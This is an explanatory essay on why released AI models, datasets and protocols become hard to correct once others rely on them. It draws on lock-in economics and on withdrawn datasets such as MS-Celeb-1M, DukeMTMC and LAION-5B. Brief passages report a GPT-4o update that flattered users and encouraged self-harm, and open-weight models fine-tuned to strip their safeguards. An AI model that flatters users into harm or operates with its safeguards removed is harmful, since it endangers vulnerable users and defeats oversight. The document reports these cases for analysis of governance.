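# How reliance on released AI artefacts makes them hard to correct, and how to keep correction possible

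## What it means to depend on a released artefact

Organisations that work with AI rarely build everything themselves. They start from models, datasets, communication protocols and benchmarks that someone else has released, and others build on the result in turn. This saves a great deal of work, but when someone finds a fault in a released artefact, fixing it takes money and time from people who had no part in making it. The expense and effort can delay, weaken or prevent the fix.

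Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data, hosts a table of supposed patient records called the "Stroke Prediction Dataset". Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined it and a similar table on diabetes, and found no information on when, where, why or how either was collected. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reported that the tables held thousands of duplicate records and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real patient data. By then researchers had published 125 studies of clinical prediction models built on the two tables. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, a medical-device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models.

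In July 2026 QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study, counted seven retracted papers and repeated the study's recommendation that Kaggle remove both tables. Kaggle had already said that neither broke its terms of service, and the stroke table was still online late that month. Some researchers defended the data by pointing to how many others used it. One responded to the criticism by listing 25 other articles. Another group defended the stroke table as "widely adopted" and cited more than 100 articles, a figure that, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), they took from the work that had exposed the table.

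### Terms

An *artefact* is anything that someone releases for others to build on: a model, a dataset, a protocol, a benchmark or a published threshold. A *dependent* is an organisation whose products, procedures or rules rely on an artefact that someone else released. A *derivative* is a new artefact made from a released one, such as a cleaned copy of a dataset or a *fine-tuned* model, which someone has trained further for their own purpose. The stroke table is an artefact, a prediction model trained on it is a derivative, and a clinic that uses the model is a dependent.

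A *correction* is any change, replacement or withdrawal made because an artefact turned out to be faulty or unwanted. *Withdrawal* means that the supplier stops providing the artefact, though copies that others hold may survive. In a *recall*, someone also removes or disables those copies. Kaggle did withdraw a different dataset in 2026, after a dental journal complained about copyright. The dataset was a folder of photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients but included film stars. People who had already downloaded the photographs kept their copies. The dataset's page now returns an error with no explanation, and Kaggle's representative did not answer when Retraction Watch asked how users learn of a removal.

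EU law makes nearly the same distinction. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. A measure can meet either definition even if it fails. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses both terms for general-purpose models, which the Commission may request a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall. Article 3 does not separately define recall for models, and it is hard to say what a recall would involve for a model that anyone can download.

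An artefact is in a *reversible state* as long as someone can still correct it and those who would bear the burden of the correction will accept that burden. *Reliance lock-in* is the state in which dependents' reliance has made a correction infeasible, or too burdensome for those who would have to make it. Much depends on who bears the burden. A releaser can delete a page with almost no effort, but a dependent's *switching cost*, the money, time and risk involved in moving to something else, may be trivial for one hospital and prohibitive for another.

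### Reach and reliance

A released artefact can be hard to correct for two reasons, which people often conflate when they call a release "irreversible". The first is reach, because copies may be on machines that the releaser does not control. The second is reliance, because dependents may be unable or unwilling to switch, even where the releaser could cut off access within an hour. Either problem can occur without the other.

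| | Dependents can move at a cost they accept | Dependents cannot or will not move |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser can change or cut off every copy | OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed | A model on the supplier's servers, built into a hospital's approved procedures (imagined case) |
| Copies lie beyond the releaser's reach | A downloadable model whose users have a better successor that fits the same software (imagined case) | The stroke table on Kaggle |

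*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The model ran on computers OpenAI controlled, and users returned to a version they already knew.

The imagined hospital is in a worse position, although its supplier has just as much control. The supplier can switch off the faulty model at any moment, but that would leave the wards without a tool they use every day, so the supplier may well leave it running.

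Users of the downloadable model may all switch voluntarily, but the old copies remain. If the old model was merely inaccurate, nobody wants it and those copies do little harm. If the fault is an ability that some holders want to keep, the remaining copies let them keep using it. Casper and colleagues report that modified downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Paying for migration does not stop these users.

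### What a releaser can still change

A *hosted model* runs on the supplier's or a cloud partner's computers, and customers use it over a network. The supplier keeps almost every means of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. A supplier that plans to discontinue a model usually announces an end date in advance, which is called *deprecation*. The supplier's control also makes the service less stable for dependents. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, whereas an organisation that runs its own copy keeps the version it tested. A dependent that fears unannounced changes therefore has a reason to prefer a copy that the releaser cannot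 change.

That copy is available for an *open-weight model*, whose learned parameters (the *weights*) anyone can download and run. The developer loses all of the host's controls over a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have taken back. It was downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The developer can publish a repaired version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot guarantee users will adopt it.

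Some influence over the use of the largest models remains after release, because few people can afford to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more at early-2025 prices. Many users therefore rely on a company to run the weights for them, and that company can stop doing so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that distribution platforms and downstream deployers hold the main remaining means of checking customers and monitoring use. Even this influence is lost with small models that can run on a personal computer.

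A dependent that holds the weights still cannot repair every fault in them. If the fault comes from the training data, someone has to rebuild the model from a different mixture, which takes data and training recipes that the developer may never have released. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) calls it a "dead end" when an organisation has built on a series of outside models and the releases then stop or no longer suit it. The organisation can keep using and fine-tuning the last model, but deeper changes take substantial effort.

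For a *dataset*, the releaser can delete the page or post a cleaned version. Neither step changes downloaded copies or models already trained on the data, as happened with the face-image datasets that their makers began withdrawing in 2019. On a site such as Kaggle, the power to correct is also split between the uploader and the site. The uploader may know where the data came from but have no interest in saying so. The site can remove the page but may not know that it should, because it relies on uploaders to describe their own data.

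A *protocol* is a published set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Its authors can issue a new version at any time, but the new rules take effect only in the programs that adopt them, and each program has its own maintainer. A program that switches early may be unable to communicate with those that have not switched, so each maintainer has some reason to wait for the others.

The last form is the *published measure*, which is either a benchmark (a standard test that people use to compare models) or a numerical threshold. The publisher can revise the number on its own page at once, but not in the contracts, rules and papers into which other people have copied it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* mentions an example from outside computing. In the 1930s, the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead came to determine an incorrect limit for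 safe exposure.

### Why replacing the file is only part of the work

Suppose the hospital uses its hosted model to draft discharge letters. An engineer may be able to switch the software to a different model in an afternoon. But the doctors have learned which mistakes the old model makes and where to look for them, and a new model will make others. The hospital's written procedure requires checks designed around the old mistakes. Its contract may name the model or promise a level of accuracy measured on it. If a ministry's guideline refers to the model, or to a score on a particular benchmark, only the ministry can change the wording. The lock-in is institutional because training, procedures, contracts and legal references have all been built around the artefact, and different people control each of them, so no single decision can replace them all.

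Certification can also make a model harder to replace. The AI Act defines a *conformity assessment* as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the law's requirements. A later change counts as a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that wants to replace the model in an assessed product therefore has to check whether the initial assessment covered the change. If it did not, the company may need to produce new evidence of compliance, even if the new model is better.

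Other work came to depend on the stroke table in the same way. Researchers wrote that one model built on it would be used at a hospital in Indonesia and that another was going into a local heart clinic. The patent belongs to two Californian universities. Adrian Barnett, who co-wrote the study, told Retraction Watch that the review articles have a "laundering effect", because very few readers go back from a review to the data behind it. If Kaggle deleted the page, the patent and the 86 reviews would remain unchanged, and any clinic that runs one of the models would have to learn of the problem some other way.

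### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet, as he put it, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter and nobody could have anticipated the air pollution; later the pollution was obvious and the alteration was hard. Collingridge called the hardening *entrenchment*. Technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one requires changing many. (Economists explain much of the same hardening by increasing returns, the tendency of a product to become more attractive as more people use it.)

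He thought people would make mistakes they could not foresee, so he advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and at little expense, does little damage, and takes little time or money to undo. That favours keeping several options open, which economists would say has an option value, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. This approach gives up economies of scale.

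AI artefacts provide exceptions to both halves of the dilemma. The fault in the stroke table was never hidden. Alexander Gibson, the study's lead author, said that anybody who ran basic checks would have seen at once that the data did not look real, and one of the papers acknowledged the missing provenance but still made clinical recommendations. The GPT-4o update was already in public use when its fault showed, and OpenAI still reversed it. The dilemma is better read as a tendency than as a law. Its strength depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed and how much people build around the artefact in the meantime.

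Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects to Collingridge's advice to keep technology easy to correct. He argues that ease of correction costs money, and a developer who cannot foresee the harms cannot work out how much to spend on it. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial. When a problem is urgent, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be more reasonable. Croy would settle for keeping some easily corrected options among those under development. He also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as Collingridge supposed, since the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems true of AI artefacts as well. Nobody can predict which dataset will prove faulty next, but data of unknown origin is now a familiar kind of fault, and guarding against it takes little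 foresight.

Reliance also has benefits, and any effort to keep artefacts correctable has to take them into account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues against releasing the most capable systems as open weights, but it credits open weights with allowing private local use, adaptation to underserved languages and independent auditing, and with reducing dependence on a few suppliers. Some of these benefits exist only because the releaser cannot access the copies.

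People also deliberately make artefacts hard to change, often for good reasons. Companies invest in a protocol because they expect it to stay the same. A safety threshold would not restrain a developer who could raise it on the day their model reached it. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from 2024 needs the model as it was then, including its faults.

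## Why a faulty artefact can stay in use: the economic models

In the 1980s, economists studying mostly typewriters, railways and video recorders asked how sensible people, each choosing what suited them best, could end up with a technology that most of them would rather replace. The reasons differ between people who have yet to choose a technology, whose case is simpler, and people who already use it.

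### Why newcomers choose the faulty one

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that compete for the same users and have increasing returns, meaning that each improves as more people adopt it. Many released artefacts have this property. Each paper that reports a score on a benchmark gives the next researcher one more result to compare with. When a model is popular, people build tools and write guides for it, and more of them learn its quirks.

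In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half are of type R, who have a natural preference for A, and half are of type S, who prefer B. Both types also count how many people have already chosen each technology. Arthur wrote the values as letters; with invented numbers they might be:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
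| S adopter | 8 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

An S adopter who arrives in an empty market picks B, which is worth 10 to them, over A, which is worth 8. But once A leads by more than 2 users, A is worth more even to an S adopter. If A has 4 users and B has 1, for example, A is worth 12 to the S adopter and B is worth 11, so they pick A. R adopters prefer A anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead grows. B wins in the same way if it leads by more than 2 users.

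Until then each type follows its own taste (we assume even at a tie), and each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The process ends for good when either technology leads by 3. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, describes the process using such end points, which mathematicians call *absorbing barriers*. One technology is certain to win eventually, after nine adopters on average with these numbers, but nobody can predict which. With three R adopters and three S adopters, all six choose A if the Rs come first and B if the Ss do. If the two types alternate, three choose each technology and the contest is still open.

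Suppose A turns out to have a fault that lowers its value to each user by 5. If users learn of this when A leads by 2, even the R adopters choose B, and A never recovers. If they learn of it when A has 22 users and B has 2, an S adopter still values A at 25 and B at 12, and so chooses A. To change that choice, somebody would have to raise the value of B by more than 13, and the amount needed grows by 1 with every new user of A.

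Arthur (1983), in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concluded that once a market has locked in, small subsidies have no effect, but a large one can swing the market and drive the leader out. A large subsidy could therefore help remove a faulty artefact, but the payments might have to continue for some time. In the example, up to eighteen newcomers in a row would have to choose B before later ones chose it without a subsidy.

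Some of Arthur's assumptions make lock-in more likely than it is in practice. In his basic model, the benefits of a technology keep growing as more people adopt it. Arthur noted that if the benefits level off, both technologies can survive. The benefits of adopting a dataset may well level off, since the hundredth paper on it probably adds less than the second. Nobody in the model owns either technology, so there is also no company to cut prices and win users back.

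Arthur also assumes that adopters know exactly what each option is worth when they choose, and this assumption works the other way. Researchers who defended the stroke table by counting the papers that used it seem to have taken its popularity as evidence that the data were sound. People who reason like this will follow a crowd even where popularity brings no benefit.

### Why existing users wait for one another

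The adopters in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, so the model cannot explain why people keep using a faulty artefact. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one was available if firms had incomplete information, but not if they all had the same preferences and complete information.

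A faulty artefact can stay in use because its users don't know whether others would follow them to a repaired version. Suppose two companies exchange messages through a faulty protocol, and someone publishes a repaired version. Each company gets a benefit of 4 if both stay with the old version, 6 if both move, and 1 if only one moves, because they can then no longer communicate. If each knows the other's figures, one company moves and the other follows, because 6 is better than 1. But suppose each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other cares enough about the repair to follow. Moving first is then worth 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 from staying, so both stay, although both would gain from moving together. A company will move first only if it thinks the chance that the other follows is above 60%.

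In this case the companies could solve the problem with a phone call, since neither has any reason to lie. What they tell each other is less reliable when their interests differ. A company that wants someone else to find the bugs in the new version may promise to follow and then delay.

Besides uncertainty, a technology's *installed base*, meaning all the dependents and systems that use it at a given time, can be an obstacle to moving away from it. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies what happens when these users can only move gradually. The early movers bear more than their share of the disadvantages of being incompatible with everyone else. As a result, users may stay although moving would be better for them as a group, which Farrell and Saloner call *excess inertia*.

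Suppose ten organisations use the faulty protocol and one of them can switch each month. Each organisation loses 1 a month for every other organisation it cannot reach, and the repair is worth 40 to each of them once all ten have switched. The first to switch cannot reach nine others in the first month, eight in the second and so on, so it loses 45 in all. The fifth loses 25. Together the ten lose 330 and gain 400, so the switch is worth making. Yet the first organisation would end up 5 worse off even if all the others were certain to follow. If the others each paid it 1, it would go ahead, but someone would have to arrange the payments.

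The last organisation to switch also loses 45, because its partners leave it one by one. Farrell and Saloner describe an installed base in this position as stranded. Organisations that switch do not bear the losses of those they leave behind, so a group can also switch too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call *excess momentum*. A quick correction can therefore harm those who are slow to switch. If the last organisation is a small clinic with no engineers, the other nine may have little reason to wait for it.

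Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a product before it is ready can be critical to whether an innovation succeeds. The same might be true of announcing a repair early. If a maintainer says in March that a corrected dataset will appear in June, people have a reason not to build on the faulty one in April.

### How long a correction stays affordable

The more organisations rely on an artefact, the more it costs to move them all, so in Collingridge's dilemma a growing installed base can set a deadline for correction. In a toy calculation with invented numbers, moving every dependent off a faulty artefact costs 10 on the day of release, and this cost doubles every six months as more organisations adopt it. The correction is worth 50, whenever it happens. After t months the cost is 10 × 2^(t/6), which is 20 after six months and 40 after a year. It reaches 50 after 6 × log₂(5) months, or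 about 14, and from then on the correction costs more than it is worth.

Anything that makes switching cheaper extends this window. If a common file format halves the cost per dependent, the total starts at 5 and takes one more doubling to reach 50, so the window lasts about 20 months. Halving the cost always adds exactly one doubling time, so it helps least where adoption is fastest. If reliance doubles every three months, the original window is seven months and halving the cost adds three. The window also includes the time users take to notice the fault. In the first example, if they take ten months, they have four left to agree on a repair and carry it out.

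This reasoning assumes that the correction stays worth 50 as the number of dependents grows, which is wrong for many faults. If a model gives bad medical advice, twice as many clinics using it means roughly twice as many patients at risk. If the value of the correction also doubles every six months, from 50 to 100 to 200, it stays at five times the cost, and the correction remains worth making however long it is delayed. Total cost then cannot explain why nobody makes the correction. The explanation has to lie in coordination, as in Farrell and Saloner's work, or in who pays.

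The second possibility does not depend on growth. Suppose switching costs each clinic 1, and the fault does 5 of harm per clinic, of which 4.5 falls on patients and 0.5 on the clinic. No clinic will switch voluntarily. This was true even of the first clinic, so an early warning would not have helped unless somebody had also made the clinics pay for the harm or paid them to switch.

In a middle case, the harm grows but the cost of switching grows faster. This is plausible when each dependent keeps adding its own procedures, contracts and derivatives. If the total cost doubles every six months and the harm doubles every twelve, the window in the example closes after about 28 months instead of 14. Anyone who claims that an artefact has become too costly to correct should therefore say how both the harm and the switching cost have changed, and whose costs they are counting.

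### When customers cannot leave, suppliers repair less

For a hosted model, the supplier decides how much effort to put into fixing faults, and its customers' switching costs affect that decision. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a formal model of one supplier and one customer. The supplier first chooses how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on mitigation (work that reduces the chance of harm). The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Inspection and monitoring both make evidence of harm more likely to emerge, and a regulator can punish the supplier only if there is such evidence.

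Monitoring costs money, so it is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds, such as by leaving or demanding compensation. Burnat and Davidson model lock-in by dividing the customer's power to act by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. When s is 9, the customer has a tenth of the power it would have if switching were free. It therefore monitors less, which produces less evidence. The supplier then expects smaller penalties and spends less on mitigation.

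To make a sale, the supplier still has to be open enough to inspection to meet the customer's purchasing rules. It goes no further, because extra openness costs money and makes punishment more likely. Burnat and Davidson use the term *proxy compliance* for a supplier that meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. They predict that as lock-in grows, a supplier's documentation will look the same while its efforts to prevent harm decline.

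Their worked example starts from a 60% chance of harm without any mitigation:

| | Switching cost | Independent audit | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0% |

Independent auditing alone would produce the result in the last row. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit level of about 0.42 is enough to remove all the harm in this example, whatever the switching cost, so easier switching adds nothing at an audit level of 1. Lock-in is also not the main source of harm here, because setting the switching cost to zero in the same equations, with no audit, still leaves a chance of harm of about 21%. Burnat and Davidson call lock-in an amplifier and say that the mechanism can operate without it.

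Burnat and Davidson's figures are illustrative, not estimated from data. Their model covers a single round with a single supplier, so the customer has no rival to switch to and the supplier has no reputation to lose. Both sides know the initial risk. The switching cost is a fixed number that neither side chooses, so the model describes how a supplier might behave once a customer depends on it but does not explain how the dependence arose. Arthur's model does explain how dependence arises, but nobody in it is responsible for repairs.

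### The typewriter dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, largely because of *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). David used it to illustrate *path dependence*, in which long-past events, some of them due to chance, have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

Arthur told the story in his working paper two years earlier. Early typewriters had various keyboard layouts, most often alphabetical. In 1873 Christopher Sholes found that the alphabetical layout made his machine jam, so he rearranged the letters to make the typing bars for most words come up from different directions. Remington's sewing-machine factory produced about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. The Dvorak layout appeared in 1932, and reports described it as 35% faster, but hardly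 anyone switched.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that there was little good evidence that Dvorak was better. The US Navy's favourable wartime tests were poorly controlled, and August Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, seems to have been involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak, people who stay with it are not making a mistake.

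Margolis and Liebowitz then broadened their criticism. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), they distinguished three claims that people make when they say that history has locked something in. The weakest is only that an early choice had lasting effects, which is true of almost any durable investment and implies no waste. The second is that people chose sensibly with what they knew and now regret it, but changing course would cost more than it would gain. The strongest is that a better outcome was feasible and worth its cost, but people failed to reach it. Only the strongest claim would show that a market had made an error it could have corrected, and they held that it rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". In a later review, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that claims of inferior lock-in had no empirical support in private markets, and that less was known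 outside them.

Their objection is strong. If a move would benefit a group by more than it costs, somebody can usually profit from arranging it. In the example of the ten organisations, the surplus is 70, so a company selling the repaired protocol could compensate the first mover and still make money. Suppliers of hosted models may do something similar, since they have a strong incentive to pay for a rival's customers to migrate.

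The argument is weaker for free artefacts. Nobody earns money when researchers stop using a bad dataset, so there may be no one to organise or fund the move. A benchmark that a regulator has written into its rules is even further from a private market. Margolis and Liebowitz also ask whether the people involved could have done better for themselves. By that test, a clinic may be choosing sensibly when it keeps a faulty model, even if the harm falls on patients who have no say in which model it uses.

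Reliance lock-in can exist without any inefficiency. A hospital that would have to spend 3 to avoid a harm of 2 is locked in to its old model, but is right to keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the fact that nobody has switched does not establish that everybody would be better off if they did. That conclusion requires evidence that a better alternative existed, that people knew of it, and that the benefits of switching would have exceeded the costs. Some of this evidence is available for the stroke table, since its faults were visible to anyone who looked and Kaggle could have removed the page at almost no cost, but nobody seems to have measured how much harm the resulting models did.

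### What the ability to undo a release is worth

A releaser has to decide whether to release an artefact before knowing whether it is faulty or whether dependents will be able to stop using it. Two economics papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed how to analyse such decisions for projects that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. If better information will arrive later, an irreversible project removes the chance to act on it, and that loss should count against the project. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, called *option value*, even for someone who does not mind risk.

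Another toy example, over two periods, shows how large this can be. An artefact yields 10 in each period if it is sound. It always works in the first period but has a 20% chance of proving faulty in the second. A fault causes a loss of 80 if the release is irreversible and 10 if the releaser can undo it.

- Irreversible release is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 2.
- Waiting for one period, and then releasing only if the artefact is sound, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
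- Reversible release is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 16.

Waiting is worth 8, four times as much as the irreversible release. A releaser who compared the irreversible release only with never releasing would still go ahead, because 2 is more than nothing. The releaser should be willing to pay up to 8 to make the release reversible, since at any higher price waiting would be better.

These results depend on the numbers. If the chance of a fault were below 12.5%, irreversible release would be better than waiting. Croy's complaint about Collingridge applies here, since a releaser who cannot foresee the harm does not know either the 20% or the 80.

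Reliance complicates the choice further, because a release that is reversible on the first day may be irreversible a year later. If q is the chance that dependents can no longer leave by the time the fault appears, a release that starts out reversible is worth 16 − 14q. Waiting is better only when q is above about 57%. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that harmful lock-in is rare, q is small and early release is the better choice.

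Waiting is also valuable only if the releaser can learn about the fault without releasing anything, which is often not possible with AI artefacts. A few basic checks would have exposed the fault in the stroke table. Learning before release was harder for the GPT-4o update, whose fault came to light only after the public had started using it. If only use reveals a fault, a releaser who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. An irreversible release would then lose 8 on average, so the releaser does best never to release, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worse than immediate irreversible release, which is worth 2. Reversible release is still worth 16, and a developer can sometimes get close to that value by releasing in stages, starting with a small group of users.

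## Withdrawn datasets and the models trained on them

In 2019 Microsoft and a research group at Duke University each took down a dataset that other researchers had been using to develop software for recognising people. Microsoft's *MS-Celeb-1M*, released in 2016, held about 10 million photographs of supposed celebrities. *DukeMTMC*, from the same year, contained video from cameras on the Duke campus that researchers used to test software that tracks people from one camera to the next. Critics had found that many of the celebrities were fairly ordinary people, that the people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the data in research papers.

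In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied what happened after the withdrawals, which they date to April 2019. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives 2 June for DukeMTMC. Peng had pointed out in a 2020 piece that the Duke data were still free to download, but the 2021 paper is a separate study with its own counts.

The three Princeton researchers chose these two from a list of 54 face and person datasets because they were the most cited of those that their makers had withdrawn. They added *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a 2007 dataset that was still available, to see how use changes over a longer period. People who use a derivative may cite only the derivative, so the researchers looked for papers that cited either an original dataset or one of its better-known derivatives. By December 2020 they had 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393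 for DukeMTMC. Peng then read a fifth of each set and 400 papers on Labeled Faces in the Wild, 946 different papers in all, and recorded which version of the data, if any, each one used.

In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, Peng found these uses:

| | Original dataset | Derivative datasets | Models already trained on the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 11 | 17 | 26 | 54 |
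| DukeMTMC | 1 | 72 | 0 | 73 |

The sample was a fifth of the papers, so the full sets would contain about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they missed some derivatives and mostly did not look beyond published research. But a paper from 2020 may describe work that began before April 2019 or was already under review by then. The data clearly stayed in circulation, but the counts do not show how many people knew about the withdrawal when they used it.

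The withdrawals may have somewhat reduced use of the original datasets. Across all years of the sample, the original DukeMTMC was used 14 times, only once in 2020, while its most popular derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, was used 142 times, including 63 in 2020. But researchers had preferred the derivative for some time, so part of this difference would probably have appeared without the withdrawal.

### How people kept using the data

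After Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, the original was still available from the Internet Archive and from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reported that people were still downloading it from Academic Torrents. Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but their 2020 sample contained more uses of the Duke data than of MS-Celeb-1M.

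Nearly all of those uses came through DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative dataset of individual pedestrians cropped from the Duke video to test whether software could recognise the same person in different pictures. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could produce the whole derivative from the original's annotations, which takes much less work than filming and labelling people from scratch. DukeMTMC-ReID belonged to a different group of researchers, so it stayed online when the Duke group took down its own page.

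MS-Celeb-1M had many errors, and five of its derivatives were cleaned versions. A cleaned derivative can be more useful to engineers because it is more accurate, but it can be just as bad for the people in the photographs, who still had not consented. Derivatives also had names such as MS1MV2, which a newcomer might not connect with a dataset that Microsoft had withdrawn.

In about half of the 2020 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, researchers downloaded a *pre-trained model*, one already trained on the dataset's photographs, so they did not need the photographs themselves. They used the model to recognise faces or as the starting point for their own model. Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of such models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 20 were still available. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reported only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December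 2022. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the later search used the dataset's name and may have missed projects that mention only a derivative.

Missing licence terms also played a part. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and forbade users to redistribute the dataset or its derivatives, but it disappeared from the web with the rest of the dataset's site. Of the 21 collections of models, three kept the non-commercial restriction, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. One programmer in an online discussion said that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not apply to trained models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Missing terms cannot explain the Duke case, because all four available derivatives of DukeMTMC kept the non-commercial restriction, and the original licence had allowed people to share and adapt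 the data.

Neither withdrawal came with a clear notice. Microsoft left a website with filler text and told the *Financial Times* that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". The Duke page returned an error. One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised in a letter to the student newspaper for breaking the university ethics board's rules by recording outdoors and sharing the data without protections. Neither group told people to stop using the data, whereas the makers of Tiny Images, another dataset from the same period, asked people to stop and to delete their copies. Peng and colleagues did not count later uses of Tiny Images, so their study cannot establish whether a clear request works better.

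Some people knew about the criticism and wanted the data anyway. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts asking where to get the withdrawn datasets, two of which mentioned the privacy investigations. One student, writing a thesis on recognising people across cameras, said that all the papers on the problem used DukeMTMC in one way or another. With any other dataset, the student would have had fewer results to compare with. In Arthur's model, this kind of benefit draws newcomers to the leading technology. Withdrawal made the data harder to get but did not remove this reason for wanting them.

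Labeled Faces in the Wild received a milder correction. When it was released, face recognition worked too poorly for commercial use, but the technology later worked very well, and companies began to report their scores on the dataset. Only 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the site gained a disclaimer that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that a system was suitable for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their scores on it. The dataset had become risky mainly because people were using it for a new purpose, and the warning came twelve years after its release.

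### LAION-5B and its replacement

Deleting a few entries could not have repaired MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC, because lack of consent affected each dataset as a whole. LAION-5B was a better candidate for repair. The non-profit LAION assembled it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, with accompanying text. Developers use such lists to train models that generate images from text. LAION-5B contains no images, so each developer has to download them from the original websites.

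*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a smaller predecessor, had already found serious problems with the way LAION released its data. It nevertheless recommended keeping the dataset open to researchers under a stricter licence rather than withdrawing it, because withdrawn datasets stay in use and outside researchers rarely get to examine data on this scale.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) then reported that LAION-5B linked to many hundreds of images known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. He also used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates, which outside organisations checked. On 19 December, LAION (2023) announced that it was taking the dataset down temporarily. It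 later complained that it had heard of the findings from the press one day before they were published, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* warns that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or to stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the actual data. If the dataset is a list of links, though, once a website deletes an illegal image, nobody can download it from there, even with an old copy of the list. The Stanford researchers reported the addresses so that the images could be deleted. Deletion does not remove copies that developers have already downloaded.

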